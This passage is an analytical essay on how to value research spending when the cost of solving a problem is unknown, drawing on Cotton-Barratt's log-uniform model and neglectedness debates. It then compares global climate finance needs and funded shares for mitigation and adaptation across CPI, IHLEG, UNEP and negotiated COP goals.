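The calculations above took N as known, but for a research problem it usually isn't. Cotton-Barratt (2014) introduced a set of essays on how to value work on such problems in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, and thought the method might also suit political lobbying.

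For a problem that is solved all at once when spending reaches an unknown threshold, Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every order of magnitude in the plausible range as equally likely to contain that threshold. The chance of success then rises smoothly with total spending, and each doubling within that range adds the same amount.

Suppose researchers have spent $1 billion on a problem without solving it, and the total required is equally likely to lie between $1 billion and $10 billion, between $10 billion and $100 billion, or between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Doubling spending to $2 billion has a probability of success of log(2) ÷ log(1,000), or about 10%. If that fails, the next doubling costs twice as much. Its chance of success is slightly higher, about 11%, because the researchers have ruled out totals below $2 billion.

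Let T be the top of the range. The chance that the next dollar solves the problem is:

1 ÷ (x × ln(T/x))

At $1 billion, another $1 million has about a one in 6,900 chance of success. This chance is nearly inversely proportional to spending but depends on the need only through a logarithm. If the top of the range were $1 quadrillion instead of $1 trillion, the chance of success from doubling spending would fall from 10% to 5%. With the top of the range as the estimated need, the funded share would be a thousand times smaller.

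People who don't know how much funding a problem needs therefore end up using absolute spending again. By the test given earlier, when returns are logarithmic, a 1% rise in the funded share reduces the slope by exactly 1%, so the two effects of need on the value of an extra dollar cancel.

Cotton-Barratt found that the value of extra research in his model is kB ÷ z, where B is the benefit of having a solution a year sooner, z is the money spent so far and k measures the chance of success. These correspond to the framework of scale, neglectedness and solvability. He had not set out to reproduce that framework, and he takes the match as some evidence that it is robust. That seems slightly generous, since the division by z comes directly from treating each order of magnitude as equally likely.

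He also considers the case where other funders will keep paying for the research anyway, so a donor's dollar mainly makes the solution arrive sooner. For nuclear fusion, he supposes spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1 trillion a year and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times today's total. Each extra dollar then returns about $22. If reaching a 50% chance took ten thousand times today's total, the return would still be about $11. The inputs are rough guesses, but the example shows that even a hundredfold error in the spending needed would only roughly halve the return.

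Cotton-Barratt concludes that solvability may matter less than scale and neglectedness, because the logarithm rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of ten. His two exceptions are a perpetual motion machine, which is probably impossible at any price, and sending people to other stars, which is possible but not soon. A donor who doesn't know how much a solution would cost should still ask whether one exists.

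### Single estimates and deadlines

Donors who act on a single estimate of an unknown need can badly misjudge the value of a contribution. Suppose the world has spent $1 billion and a group of donors can add another $1 billion. If they believe the need is exactly $1.5 billion, they will be certain that their contribution will solve the problem. If the need could lie anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion, as above, they have a 10% chance of solving it.

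*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns against relying on a single estimate because some people argue that AI alignment is not on track but that one focused push would solve it. The more uncertain the difficulty, the less likely any push is to make the difference. A reader pointed out that a single estimate can also make funding look less useful than it is. If the donors estimated that solving the problem would take $5 billion, their money would look useless, but allowing for the possibility that the problem is easier would still give it a 10% chance of making the difference.

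The model in that essay also assumes a deadline for finding a solution, so the relevant spending is the total that other people will have spent by then. If a small field is growing fast, its current budget makes it look more neglected than it will be by the deadline. This matters for AI safety if, as many of its researchers believe, safety methods have to be ready before a certain kind of system is built.

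### How far the result depends on the distribution

The return to absolute spending depends on how likely one thinks each possible need is. The table compares four beliefs about a problem after $1 billion, and then $10 billion, has been spent on it without success.

| Belief about the total required | Chance that the next $1 million succeeds, after $1 billion | The same, after $10 billion | Fall |
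|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto distribution, with a 10% chance of success per doubling | 0.0152% | 0.0015% | 10 times |
| Each order of magnitude up to $1 trillion equally likely | 0.0145% | 0.0022% | 6.7 times |
| Bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on $32 billion | 0.0060% | 0.0022% | 2.7 times |
| Each dollar amount up to $1 trillion equally likely | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | none |

The Pareto distribution represents complete ignorance of scale. Cotton-Barratt discusses it as the natural starting point for someone who knows only how much work has failed to solve a problem. The distribution implies that the value of the next dollar is exactly proportional to 1/x, where x is the amount already spent, and that the problem is certainly solvable.

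The bell curve here has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the need lies between $3.2 billion and $320 billion. This belief is still vague, but someone who holds it expects the first billion dollars to go mostly to preparation. Under this belief, a budget ten times larger reduces the value of the next dollar by less than a factor of three, far less than the factor of ten implied by the rule that ten times the resources makes progress ten times harder.

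With the belief in the last row, past spending makes almost no difference. That belief treats every dollar amount as equally likely, which implies a 90% chance that the need exceeds $100 billion. This assumes quite a lot of knowledge about the problem, even though it may sound like ignorance.

Cotton-Barratt gives two cases in which his approximation fails. If part of the job is repetitive and has a known cost, success is impossible below that cost. If a slow method would certainly work, the total needed can't exceed that method's cost, and much of the probability is concentrated at that amount. A commenter on the tractability essay used COVID vaccines as an example. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million offered no appreciable chance of vaccinating billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion did.

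Climate change resembles these cases, so its estimated need is informative and should not be ignored. The log-uniform model fits much of AI safety better.

A newer model has no fixed threshold. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) studies someone who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed budget of effort among them. Only work on good approaches can succeed, and the rate of success depends on how hard the problem is. A long run of failure could therefore mean either that the problem is hard or that none of the approaches tried was good, and total spending doesn't show which.

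### Fields made up of many problems

AI safety and climate research both consist of many separate questions, so a single threshold may not describe either field well. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns across a whole field will also be roughly logarithmic if three conditions hold: the costs of solving its problems are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, expensive problems are no more valuable to solve on average than cheap ones, and no single discovery is far more valuable than the others.

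Under those conditions, a field has about as many problems that cost $1 million to $10 million to solve as problems that cost $10 million to $100 million. Solving either group does about the same amount of good, but the second costs ten times as much. This pattern appears whether people always pick the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost or know only which problems are easiest, so it doesn't depend heavily on how well they choose.

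He tested a less favorable case, in which people know nothing and work on everything in parallel. He simulated a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each taking 5% more work than the one before. If returns were logarithmic, the next unit of work would become half as valuable when total effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units. In the simulation its value fell by a factor of only 1.4, or 1.9 with 200 problems. So the approximation is worse when a field is running out of questions, though he doubts that real fields run out in this way.

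Drug research provides some evidence of logarithmic returns. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year stayed roughly level while spending grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt cautions that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation. He also cites a study comparing the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number, which found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in new ones.

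Counting first-rate contributors is an uncertain way to measure progress. But if square-root returns do hold in young fields, a small budget is a weaker sign that the next dollar is valuable than it would be under logarithmic returns. The value of the next dollar becomes V ÷ (2√(xN)), so need and past spending reduce it in the same proportion. A budget a hundred times larger then makes the next dollar a tenth as valuable, compared with a hundredth under logarithmic returns.

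80,000 Hours says that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically". The evidence for this comes mostly from fields whose problems are one-off and unlike one another. It applies less to building wind farms, so the claim seems safer for research than for most climate finance.

Someone who worked on the framework at 80,000 Hours replied to *Against neglectedness* that complications like these probably narrow the difference between AI safety and climate change but don't reverse their order. They added that 80,000 Hours' overall judgement already put the two closer together than the raw scores did.

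### Estimating marginal value directly

In 2019 a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, questioned whether donors need a separate neglectedness score. The framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness is meant for people who can't estimate the value of the next dollar, but anyone who knew all three factors could calculate that value.

The researcher's alternative defines tractability as the fraction of a problem that an extra dollar would solve, which is f′(x/N) ÷ N in the notation used here. Current spending is then one of several factors in tractability. It shows how far along the returns curve a problem is, while political opposition, economic incentives and the need for coordination help determine the curve's shape. A donor would first rank problems by importance divided by current spending, then ask whether the other factors differ enough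 to change the order.

The critique recommends skipping this procedure where possible and estimating what a particular project would achieve. One of its examples is a calculation that a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids would save lives at $2.50 each. This figure doesn't depend on how much the world spends on asteroids, but it holds only if nobody else builds the system first, so a donor still has to know what others plan to do.

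This is good advice for most high-stakes choices, because people then argue about results rather than about the word "neglected". It also avoids assuming diminishing returns. But for some problems there is very little to calculate with. One reader said they would struggle to estimate how much good $1,000 would do in technical AI safety research, and felt at least somewhat more confident estimating the three factors separately.

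That reader found solvability the hardest of the three. They suggested that, if returns diminish, a donor could instead ask how many resources it would take to solve AI safety completely. A second reader doubted that this differed from estimating the value directly, since both require some idea of what it would cost to "solve" AI safety.

The proposal does have some use. If returns diminish throughout, the next dollar does at least as much good as the average dollar still needed to solve the problem, and no more than the average dollar spent so far. The lower limit is the value of solving the rest of the problem divided by the funding gap. For example, the $200 problem on the square-root curve is half solved after $50. The first half cost $50, so each dollar solved 1% of the problem on average. The remaining half would cost $150, or 0.33% per dollar. The next dollar would solve 0.50%, which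 is between the two averages.

An estimate of need can therefore set a minimum for the value of the next dollar. A larger funding gap lowers that minimum unless solving the rest of the problem is worth more. For AI safety, a donor would also need to know how much of the problem past spending has solved. If AI safety turns out to be all-or-nothing, returns don't diminish throughout, and the minimum no longer holds.

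## Climate needs estimated from global scenarios

Kurum put climate needs at $7.5 trillion to $9 trillion a year, close to the Climate Policy Initiative's averages of $7.8 trillion a year until 2030 and $9 trillion a year from 2031 to 2035. These are top-down estimates, derived by starting from a temperature goal and working out the investment needed to reach it. Such estimates vary widely, and the funded share of climate work ranges from about a third to about a fifth depending on the estimate.

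### From a temperature to a sum of money

Modellers make a top-down estimate in four steps:

1. They choose a goal, usually limiting warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century.
2. They model an energy system, and sometimes land use as well, that would meet the goal. This gives a schedule of power plants, vehicles, heat pumps and other equipment for each year.
3. They put a price on each item.
4. They add up the investment and express it as an annual sum.

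Suppose a scenario requires 1,000 gigawatts of new solar power a year, at $700 million per gigawatt. The estimated need for solar is then $700 billion a year. If panels get cheaper and a gigawatt costs $500 million, the estimate falls to $500 billion, though the climate goal is the same.

Two models can meet the same goal with very different equipment, such as a power sector run entirely on renewables or one that keeps some fossil-fuel plants and captures their carbon. The Climate Policy Initiative's *Assessing Top-Down Climate Finance Needs* (2025) explains how the group collects other organisations' scenarios and makes them comparable, without favouring one approach. Its researchers found nearly 100 relevant publications, including work by the International Energy Agency (IEA), the consultancy McKinsey and the research firm BloombergNEF. They cut more than 2,000 figures to about 500, partly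 to avoid double counting. The latest edition uses 19 sources.

The researchers sort the figures into common categories, convert them to a single year's dollars and turn cumulative totals into annual ones. If a scenario ends in 2030, they extend its annual average to 2050, which may understate needs that grow over time.

For each technology, they report the lowest, highest and average estimates. In their example, one source puts the need for renewables at $150 billion a year, a second at $350 billion and a third at $300 billion to $450 billion. The range is $150 billion to $450 billion, and the average is $292 billion.

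The totals are harder to interpret because the low total is the sum of the lowest estimates for each sector, and the high total is the sum of the highest. Suppose two scenarios each require $6 trillion a year. The first puts $4 trillion into energy and $2 trillion into transport, and the second does the reverse. The low total would be $4 trillion and the high total $8 trillion, although both scenarios require $6 trillion. The Climate Policy Initiative acknowledges that its totals don't describe any single scenario. Its low total could be less than any of the underlying scenarios requires.

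Omissions lower the estimates further. The researchers found no usable figures for aviation, shipping, rail or waste, and they leave out investment that older scenarios called for before 2024 but that never happened. They recommend using the results as "a general guideline for the scale of investment required".

### How much of the need is funded

In *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026) counted $2.01 trillion of climate finance in 2024 and estimated about $2.06 trillion for 2025. Their lowest estimate of need is $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, which they call a lower bound and not a target. Dividing the 2025 estimate by this need gives a funded share of 33%.

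Dividing $2.06 trillion by $6.2 trillion slightly overstates the funded share, because the spending figure includes adaptation and the need covers only mitigation. Mitigation alone received $1.91 trillion in 2024, or 31% of the lowest estimated need. The $6.2 trillion is also an average for 2031 to 2035, so current spending is being compared with a need several years away. Against the average need for 2025 to 2030, the funded share is 24%.

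*Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (Naran, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) gives the top of the range, estimating the 2023 funding gap at $4.4 trillion to $8 trillion. Climate finance that year was $1.9 trillion, so the implied need was $6.3 trillion to $9.9 trillion, of which 19% to 30% was funded.

The headline estimate of need can rise even when the task has not changed. In the 2025 methodology, the average need until 2030 was $7.5 trillion a year, compared with $7.8 trillion now. But the older figure was in 2022 dollars, and only 97% of it was for mitigation, according to an earlier edition of the Climate Policy Initiative's summary. If we count only mitigation and convert to 2024 dollars, the older figure is also $7.8 trillion.

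Current spending is uncertain too, because the organizations that track it count different things. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Global landscape of energy transition finance 2025* (2025) reports $2.4 trillion invested in the energy transition in 2024, more than the Climate Policy Initiative counted for all climate work.

Abraham and colleagues counted only $1 billion of investment in electricity grids in 2024, because it is hard to tell which power lines serve renewables, while the IEA counted $388 billion. The Climate Policy Initiative's estimates of need include grids, so part of its funding gap is money that utilities already spend. Rail has the opposite problem, because the Initiative counts existing investment but has no estimate of need.

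The Indian government's *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*, a submission to a UN committee that reviews climate finance, calls for closer examination of the scope, methods and data behind the $2 trillion spending total.

### Other estimates of global need

The Independent High-Level Expert Group on Climate Finance (IHLEG), which reports to the presidencies of the UN climate conferences, estimates in *Raising ambition and accelerating delivery of climate finance* (2024) that the global need will be $6.3 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year by 2030. Of this, $2.7 trillion to $2.8 trillion is for advanced economies, $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion is for China and the rest is for other developing countries, according to a passage reproduced on the website Vote Earth Now. The global need rises to $7 trillion to $8.1 trillion by 2035.

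In its 2025 update, which covers fewer countries, IHLEG estimates that developing countries other than China need $3.2 trillion a year by 2035, including $2.05 trillion for clean energy. The 2024 figure for those countries was $2.3 trillion to $2.5 trillion, but that was for 2030, so the increase doesn't show that the experts have become more pessimistic. IHLEG (2025) expects $1.3 trillion of the total to come from outside these countries, compared with about $190 billion now.

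In the IPCC's 2022 report on mitigation, scenarios that limit warming to 2°C or 1.5°C required average annual investment between 2020 and 2030 to be three to six times the level at the time. This implies that 17% to 33% of the need was funded. The multiple does not apply to today's spending, because climate finance has almost doubled since 2020.

The table compares the dollar estimates with spending in 2024. It uses mitigation finance where the estimate covers only mitigation.

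| Estimate | Period | Covers | Need per year | Funded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, lowest | 2031–35 | Mitigation | $6.2 trillion | 31% |
| Abraham and colleagues, average | 2025–30 | Mitigation | $7.8 trillion | 24% |
| Naran and colleagues, full range | 2024–30 | Mitigation and adaptation | $6.3–9.9 trillion | 20–32% |
| IHLEG | 2030 | Mitigation and adaptation | $6.3–6.7 trillion | 30–32% |
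| IHLEG | 2035 | Mitigation and adaptation | $7–8.1 trillion | 25–29% |

Much of the variation comes from what each estimate measures. The IPCC's multiple allows for a weaker goal than 1.5°C. IHLEG gives needs for single years, while the Climate Policy Initiative averages over several. Some totals include adaptation. Price assumptions also differ, since a scenario published in 2022 may assume solar panels and batteries cost more than they do today.

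IHLEG's range for 2030 is one group's estimate, while the Climate Policy Initiative's much wider range shows how far different models disagree. IHLEG's range is therefore not more reliable just because it is narrower.

The estimates aren't independent either. The Climate Policy Initiative uses scenarios from the IEA and the IPCC, and IHLEG thanks staff of the Climate Policy Initiative and the IEA for their help. The estimates' rough agreement on $6 trillion or more is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had worked separately.

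### Gross investment, extra investment and net cost

These totals are mostly gross investment, the full price of the equipment. Some of that money would otherwise have been spent on something else with the same use. Suppose a battery car costs $40,000, a similar petrol car costs $35,000, and the battery car saves its owner $1,000 a year in fuel for ten years. The gross investment is $40,000, but the extra investment is $5,000. After fuel savings, the owner is $5,000 better off than with the petrol car, ignoring interest.

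If a climate plan calls for another ten million of these cars a year, the funding gap is $400 billion by the first definition and $50 billion by the second. By the third, there is no gap. Buyers may still need help, because they must pay upfront and the savings arrive over ten years.

Estimates of actual spending differ in the same way. Abraham and colleagues count $492 billion for low-carbon transport in 2024, including the full price of electric vehicles, while the IEA counts $312 billion because it includes only the extra cost of efficient vehicles. The two estimates also cover somewhat different kinds of transport, however.

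The definition matters just as much for the whole economy. Naran and colleagues estimate that a path to net-zero emissions would take an average of $8.1 trillion a year in energy-related sectors from 2024 to 2050. About $0.9 trillion of that would still go to high-carbon equipment, leaving $7.2 trillion for low-carbon investment. The world invested about $1.8 trillion in mitigation in 2023, so the usual calculation gives an annual gap of $5.4 trillion.

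But low-carbon investment is already on course to average $3.5 trillion a year, according to the same analysis. Measured from that level, the gap is $3.7 trillion. Of this, $1.8 trillion would come from redirecting money that would otherwise go to high-carbon equipment. The remaining $1.9 trillion, only about a third of the $5.4 trillion, is the rise in total investment.

The $1.9 trillion probably understates what the world must add to present trends, because the expected path draws on several scenarios, including one in which governments keep all their climate promises on time. However, the estimate leaves out fuel savings, which would lower the net cost.

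The Climate Policy Initiative tells readers to view its estimates as investment opportunities rather than costs. That is reasonable advice for an investor or a finance ministry, but the funding gap is less useful to a donor when investors will meet more of the need on their own.

Most current spending is commercial too. In 2024, grants came to $134 billion and cheap public loans to $51 billion, together about 9% of climate finance. Grants are probably the closest category in these accounts to money spent for the climate's sake, and they alone exceed the $100 billion at which 80,000 Hours' neglectedness score reaches zero.

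### The forecast of $6 trillion by 2028

In June 2025, the Climate Policy Initiative said that climate finance could reach $6 trillion a year by 2028 if it kept growing at its recent average of 26% a year. That growth would nearly close the gap between funding and the lowest estimate of need within five years.

A year later, the Climate Policy Initiative reported that growth had slowed from 30% in 2021 to 6% in 2024, and estimated 2–3% for 2025. Reaching $6 trillion by 2028 would now take growth of 43% a year. There were already signs of the slowdown when Naran and colleagues published the forecast, since their report included an early estimate of about 6.5% growth for 2024.

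The Climate Policy Initiative now says that at these rates, spending won't meet even the lowest need until "well into the 2030s". That is optimistic, because climate finance growing at 6% a year from 2025 would not reach $6.2 trillion until about 2044. At 2.5%, it would take until about 2070.

Slower growth in spending doesn't necessarily mean slower progress, because the same money buys more when equipment gets cheaper. Abraham and colleagues think this explains some of the slowdown, but they also report that investment in large solar farms and onshore wind fell in 2025. They attribute the fall mainly to China, where new electricity pricing rules had made investors uncertain. A funded share measured in dollars doesn't distinguish a drop in prices from a drop in construction. If the estimate of need still uses old prices, cheaper panels could make the world look further behind.

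### Needs after 1.5°C

Unmet investment needs accumulate. According to Abraham and colleagues, if mitigation finance resumed its 15% average growth, it would meet the lowest annual need in 2033, but by then the world would have invested at least $16 trillion less than the scenarios call for. Meeting the annual need that year would not put emissions back on the original path.

Guterres already expects the world to pass 1.5°C. These scenarios limit warming to 1.5°C "by the end of this century", so temperatures in them can go above the limit and come back down. Bringing temperatures down would mean removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. A scenario that assumed investment would start on time in 2021 or 2024 doesn't give the cost of starting late and reversing the excess.

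Governments could instead aim for the least warming they can still achieve. There would then be no single estimated need, because limiting warming to 1.6°C would cost more than limiting it to 1.8°C, and 1.8°C would cost more than 2°C.

Such a cost schedule would be more useful than one total because it would show what each further tenth of a degree costs. The Climate Policy Initiative wants modellers to publish more alternatives to net zero, but only a minority of institutions have.

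### Spending that cost-benefit models recommend

A target-based estimate starts with a fixed temperature target and calculates the cost of meeting it. Cost-benefit models also calculate the temperature. The best policy in these models is to cut emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost as much as the harm that tonne would cause.

Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of harm, and three measures would each avoid a tonne, at costs of $50, $150 and $300. A cost-benefit model would include the first two, for a total of $200. A strict temperature target might require all three, at a cost of $500. If new research put the harm at $350 a tonne, the model would include the third too.

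The results depend heavily on assumptions about climate damage and how much weight future people deserve. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize in economics for this kind of modelling, used his DICE model to argue for a path that reaches about 3.5°C of warming in 2100. *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (Hänsel et al., 2020) updated the model's climate science and damage estimates and ran it with a range of experts' views on future generations. Staying within 2°C was optimal under about three-quarters of those views, and staying within 1.5°C was optimal under about a third.

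Advocates of a fixed target can reply that damage estimates are too uncertain to calculate an optimal temperature precisely, and that a limit protects against disasters the models leave out. These are good reasons to aim for a lower temperature than a cost-benefit model recommends, but they don't show that every measure needed to reach 1.5°C is worth its price.

If a funding gap were measured against the cost-benefit optimum, a donor could expect each dollar of unfunded work up to that point to do at least a dollar's worth of good, provided the model is right. This isn't guaranteed when the gap is measured against a temperature target, because the last steps needed to reach the target may cost more than the harm they prevent.

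Naran and colleagues cite losses of 15% of world GDP by 2050 from 2°C of warming, and 30% by 2100 from 3°C. Losses of that size would justify very large budgets, but these estimates of total damage don't show how much damage the final trillion dollars of a 1.5°C programme would prevent.

### What the next dollar achieves

A scenario estimates how much funding is needed, but not how much each additional dollar would achieve. The sector figures from Abraham and colleagues show how misleading it can be to infer one from the other. The table uses their multiples to calculate the funded share and gap in each sector, and includes the UN estimates they cite of how much each sector could cut annual emissions by 2030.

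| Sector | Mitigation finance, 2024 | Funded share | Funding gap per year | Possible cut in emissions by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $952 billion | 40% | $1.4 trillion | 12.2 billion tonnes |
| Transport | $492 billion | 25% | $1.5 trillion | 3.2 billion tonnes |
| Buildings | $359 billion | 27% | $1.0 trillion | 3.2 billion tonnes |
| Industry | $28 billion | 3% | $0.8 trillion | 4.4 billion tonnes |
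| Farming, forests and land | $8 billion | Under 1% | $1.2 trillion | 8 billion tonnes |

Transport has the largest funding gap in dollars, and farming, forests and land have the smallest share of their needs funded. Energy has the largest share funded, yet it also has the largest potential emissions cut per dollar of its gap, at about 8.5 tonnes per $1,000. Farming, forests and land come second at 6.6 tonnes, and transport is last at 2.2.

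These ratios are crude. They compare a year's investment with a year's emissions, and they average over a whole sector, so the next project funded could do much better or worse. But they rank the sectors differently from both the gap and the funded share. The extremely low funded share for land may also be partly an error, because the trackers have little data on private investment outside energy.

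Scenarios also leave out much of what a donor might pay for. According to the Climate Policy Initiative, most models estimate the cost of equipment and omit policy work, training, and research and development. The $7.8 trillion therefore excludes a charity's campaign for faster power line permits, even though the campaign could bring forward billions of dollars of investment if it succeeds.

Not every dollar that narrows the gap reduces emissions. A solar farm counts in full towards the funded share whether it replaces a coal plant or only adds to the electricity supply. About 80% of public finance for mitigation in energy went to wind and solar in 2024, and Abraham and colleagues consider both commercially viable. They want governments to move that money to grids and other projects that investors avoid.

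## Climate needs estimated from national plans and adaptation costs

Global scenarios put climate needs at $6 trillion a year or more. The climate plans that developing countries have priced add up to less than a tenth of that.

Analysts use the plans to make a bottom-up estimate. Each government lists the projects it wants and prices as many as it can, and the analysts add up the prices. Suppose a coastal country plans 200 kilometres of sea wall at $5 million per kilometre, 50 clinics at $2 million each, and a storm-warning system it hasn't priced. Its costed needs are $1.1 billion, and the warning system counts as zero. A neighbour with the same coast that hasn't priced any of its projects adds nothing to the total.

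### What 98 countries asked for

Every four years, a finance committee under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) collects estimates of what developing countries' climate needs will cost, in a report known as the Needs Determination Report. The latest, UNFCCC's *Second report on the determination of the needs of developing country Parties* (2024), covers eight kinds of national document. More countries include cost estimates in their nationally determined contributions, the climate plans they submit under the Paris Agreement, than in any other kind.

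Those plans contain 5,760 needs from 142 countries. Only 98 countries estimated costs, covering 2,753 needs (48%). The needs with estimates total $5.0 trillion to $6.9 trillion, nearly all of it for the period to 2030. The committee converts this total to $455 billion to $584 billion a year, a rough figure because some plans start in 2015 and others in 2020.

About 79% of the costed needs are for mitigation, or roughly $360 billion a year at the lower total. The committee also reviewed top-down models, which put developing countries' mitigation needs at $1.1 trillion to $2.4 trillion a year until 2030. The $360 billion in the plans is therefore 15% to 33% of the modeled needs.

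Missing countries explain much of the difference. The costed needs for Eastern Asia, which includes China, total $12 billion and come from one country. IHLEG's estimate for China alone is more than $1 trillion a year. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the largest totals came from Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Panama, so Brazil and Mexico must have costed very little or nothing.

Some countries' cost estimates cover all the investment in their plan, while others cover only the part they want funded from abroad. The committee can't consistently separate a project's full cost from its extra cost over a high-carbon alternative, and it doesn't adjust for inflation.

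A few countries have a large effect on the total. Three account for 47% of it, and seven in Southern Asia account for about four-fifths of the difference between the low and high totals. The choice of document has an even larger effect. In another type of report, one country lists $26.8 trillion of needs between 2021 and 2060, an average of $670 billion a year, which is more than all 98 countries together asked for in their climate plans.

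The committee's first report, in 2021, found $5.8 trillion to $5.9 trillion of needs in the plans of 78 countries. The second report covers 20 more countries, but its minimum estimate is lower. Twenty-eight countries had raised their estimates and 17 had cut them, either because they now counted only international support or because they had costed their projects in more detail.

The committee says its report doesn't determine what developing countries need, and dividing spending by the report's total would be a poor way to estimate the share of needs that is funded. The calculation would include all spending in China but almost none of China's needs, making developing countries look much better funded than they are.

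### Two ways to price adaptation

Adaptation has no equivalent to mitigation's agreed temperature goal, because a town can choose to protect itself against the worst flood in fifty years or the worst in five hundred. *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (Neufeldt, Hammill and colleagues, 2025) defines the adaptation gap as the difference between what people have done and a goal that society sets. According to the report, that goal depends largely on how much climate damage people will tolerate, and also reflects limited resources and competing priorities. The need for adaptation also grows with any warming that mitigation fails to prevent.

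The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes these reports each year and estimates the cost of adaptation in two ways. One uses models of the cost in each sector, such as coastal defence or farming. The other uses the costs in national plans and extrapolates to countries that gave none. For example, if the countries that gave costs reported needing an average of $30 per person, an analyst might assume that the others need the same.

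UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* puts developing countries' needs in 2035 at $310 billion a year by the first method and $365 billion by the second. Much of the second figure probably comes from extrapolation. The adaptation needs that countries priced in their nationally determined contributions total only about $73 billion a year, although UNEP also uses separate adaptation plans and looks at a later year.

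The two methods used to disagree much more. For 2030, UNEP's 2023 report gave $215 billion from models and $387 billion from plans. The narrower range is encouraging, but it understates the uncertainty. In the studies that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviewed in 2022, cost estimates for 2030 ranged from $15 billion to $411 billion, with a median of $127 billion.

UNEP's 2026 report, which draws on both national plans and models, estimates adaptation needs at about $305 billion a year by 2035, according to Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* (2026). That figure excludes most of the needs of private companies and households, which could add $260 billion a year in the 2030s.

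Developed countries provided $28.2 billion of public adaptation finance to developing countries in 2024. Some press accounts give a range of up to $31.7 billion, and Down To Earth reaches $31.4 billion by adding private money that the public finance helped to raise. The table adds the $28.2 billion to the roughly $50 billion a year that UNEP estimates developing countries' own governments spend on adaptation.

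| Estimate of need | Need per year by 2035 | Funded share, international public finance only | Funded share, with domestic public spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 report, models | $310 billion | 9% | 25% |
| 2025 report, national plans | $365 billion | 8% | 21% |
| 2026 report, both | $305 billion | 9% | 26% |

UN officials such as Guterres usually compare the need with international finance, which is a fair measure of how much of the cost rich countries' governments are paying. But the need covers adaptation whoever pays for it, so the last column is a better measure of how much adaptation is funded.

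Both columns may overstate what donors contribute. Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026) reports that loans, which borrowers must repay, made up 55% of adaptation finance in 2024, and that about half the lending was on commercial terms. Down To Earth also reports a review of 111 investments made by 13 funds and facilities. The review found that only 15 had a strong adaptation rationale, 75 treated resilience as a secondary benefit, and 21 had no direct adaptation focus.

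### What a single climate figure conceals

Based on the Climate Policy Initiative's figures, mitigation is 24% to 31% funded worldwide. By the usual measure, adaptation in developing countries is about 9% funded. It looks far more neglected than mitigation mostly because this measure leaves out domestic public spending, while the mitigation figure includes domestic and private money. Including domestic public spending raises adaptation's funded share to about 26%.

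Combining mitigation and adaptation into one funded share would hide a shortage of adaptation money, because the sums for mitigation are so much larger. Adding the 2026 adaptation figures to the Climate Policy Initiative's average mitigation need of $7.8 trillion gives a combined funded share of about 25%. If all adaptation spending stopped, that share would fall by only one percentage point.

Adaptation also depends much more on public money than mitigation does, because a sea wall usually earns nothing for whoever builds it, while a solar farm sells electricity. At COP31, Türkiye signed a memorandum with China for about $15 billion of renewable energy, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. The Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, received pledges of about $50 million at the same conference. Its target for 2026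 to 2029 is at least $1.2 billion.

Neufeldt and colleagues estimate that private investors provide roughly $5 billion a year for developing countries' public adaptation priorities and could provide about $50 billion. Even the higher sum would leave most of the need to governments and donors. A donor who pays for a sea wall is therefore less likely to be funding something an investor would have funded than a donor who pays for a solar farm.

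Neufeldt and colleagues also report that each dollar spent on coastal protection avoids $14 of damage. If so, many coastal projects are worth funding whatever the size of the funding gap. But the next project may avoid less damage per dollar, since planners tend to protect the most exposed and valuable coasts first.

Adaptation needs alone differ widely between countries, which a single total doesn't show. According to Down To Earth, the least developed countries and small island states together need only $49 billion to $51 billion a year. The Mail & Guardian reports that tripling adaptation finance would cover 49% to 84% of their needs, compared with 20% to 29% for developing countries as a whole.

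Some of the world's most vulnerable countries have a larger share of their needs funded than other countries do. Yet low-income countries may have to spend around 4% of their GDP on adaptation. Their needs are small in dollars partly because their economies are small, and a dollar spent there may still do more good than one spent where the funding gap is larger.

### Goals that governments negotiated

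At COP29 in Baku in 2024, governments agreed on a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035 for climate action in developing countries, with developed countries taking the lead. They also called for $1.3 trillion a year by 2035 from public and private sources together. Both sums cover mitigation and adaptation.

NRDC, an American environmental group, lists the negotiating groups' opening demands. African countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year by 2030, Arab countries for $1.1 trillion from 2025 to 2029, and the Like-Minded Developing Countries for at least $1 trillion from 2025 to 2030. Negotiators kept the African countries' figure but moved the date from 2030 to 2035.

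The $1.3 trillion also matches IHLEG's estimate of the outside finance that developing countries other than China need by 2035, so it is closer to a calculated need than the $300 billion is.

The UN estimates that adaptation alone requires $305 billion, but the $300 billion pledge has to pay for mitigation as well. Daily Sabah's *Rich countries fall well short of climate funding* (2026) describes the pledge as close to the UN's estimate, so a reader could easily conclude that keeping the pledge would almost close the gap.

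Inflation widens the gap between the need and the goal. UNEP expects the $305 billion need to reach $420 billion in 2035 prices, but the $300 billion goal is not adjusted for inflation, as Mail & Guardian's *Developing nations at risk as climate adaptation finance lags* (2025) points out. At the same rate of inflation, $300 billion in 2035 would buy what about $218 billion buys now.

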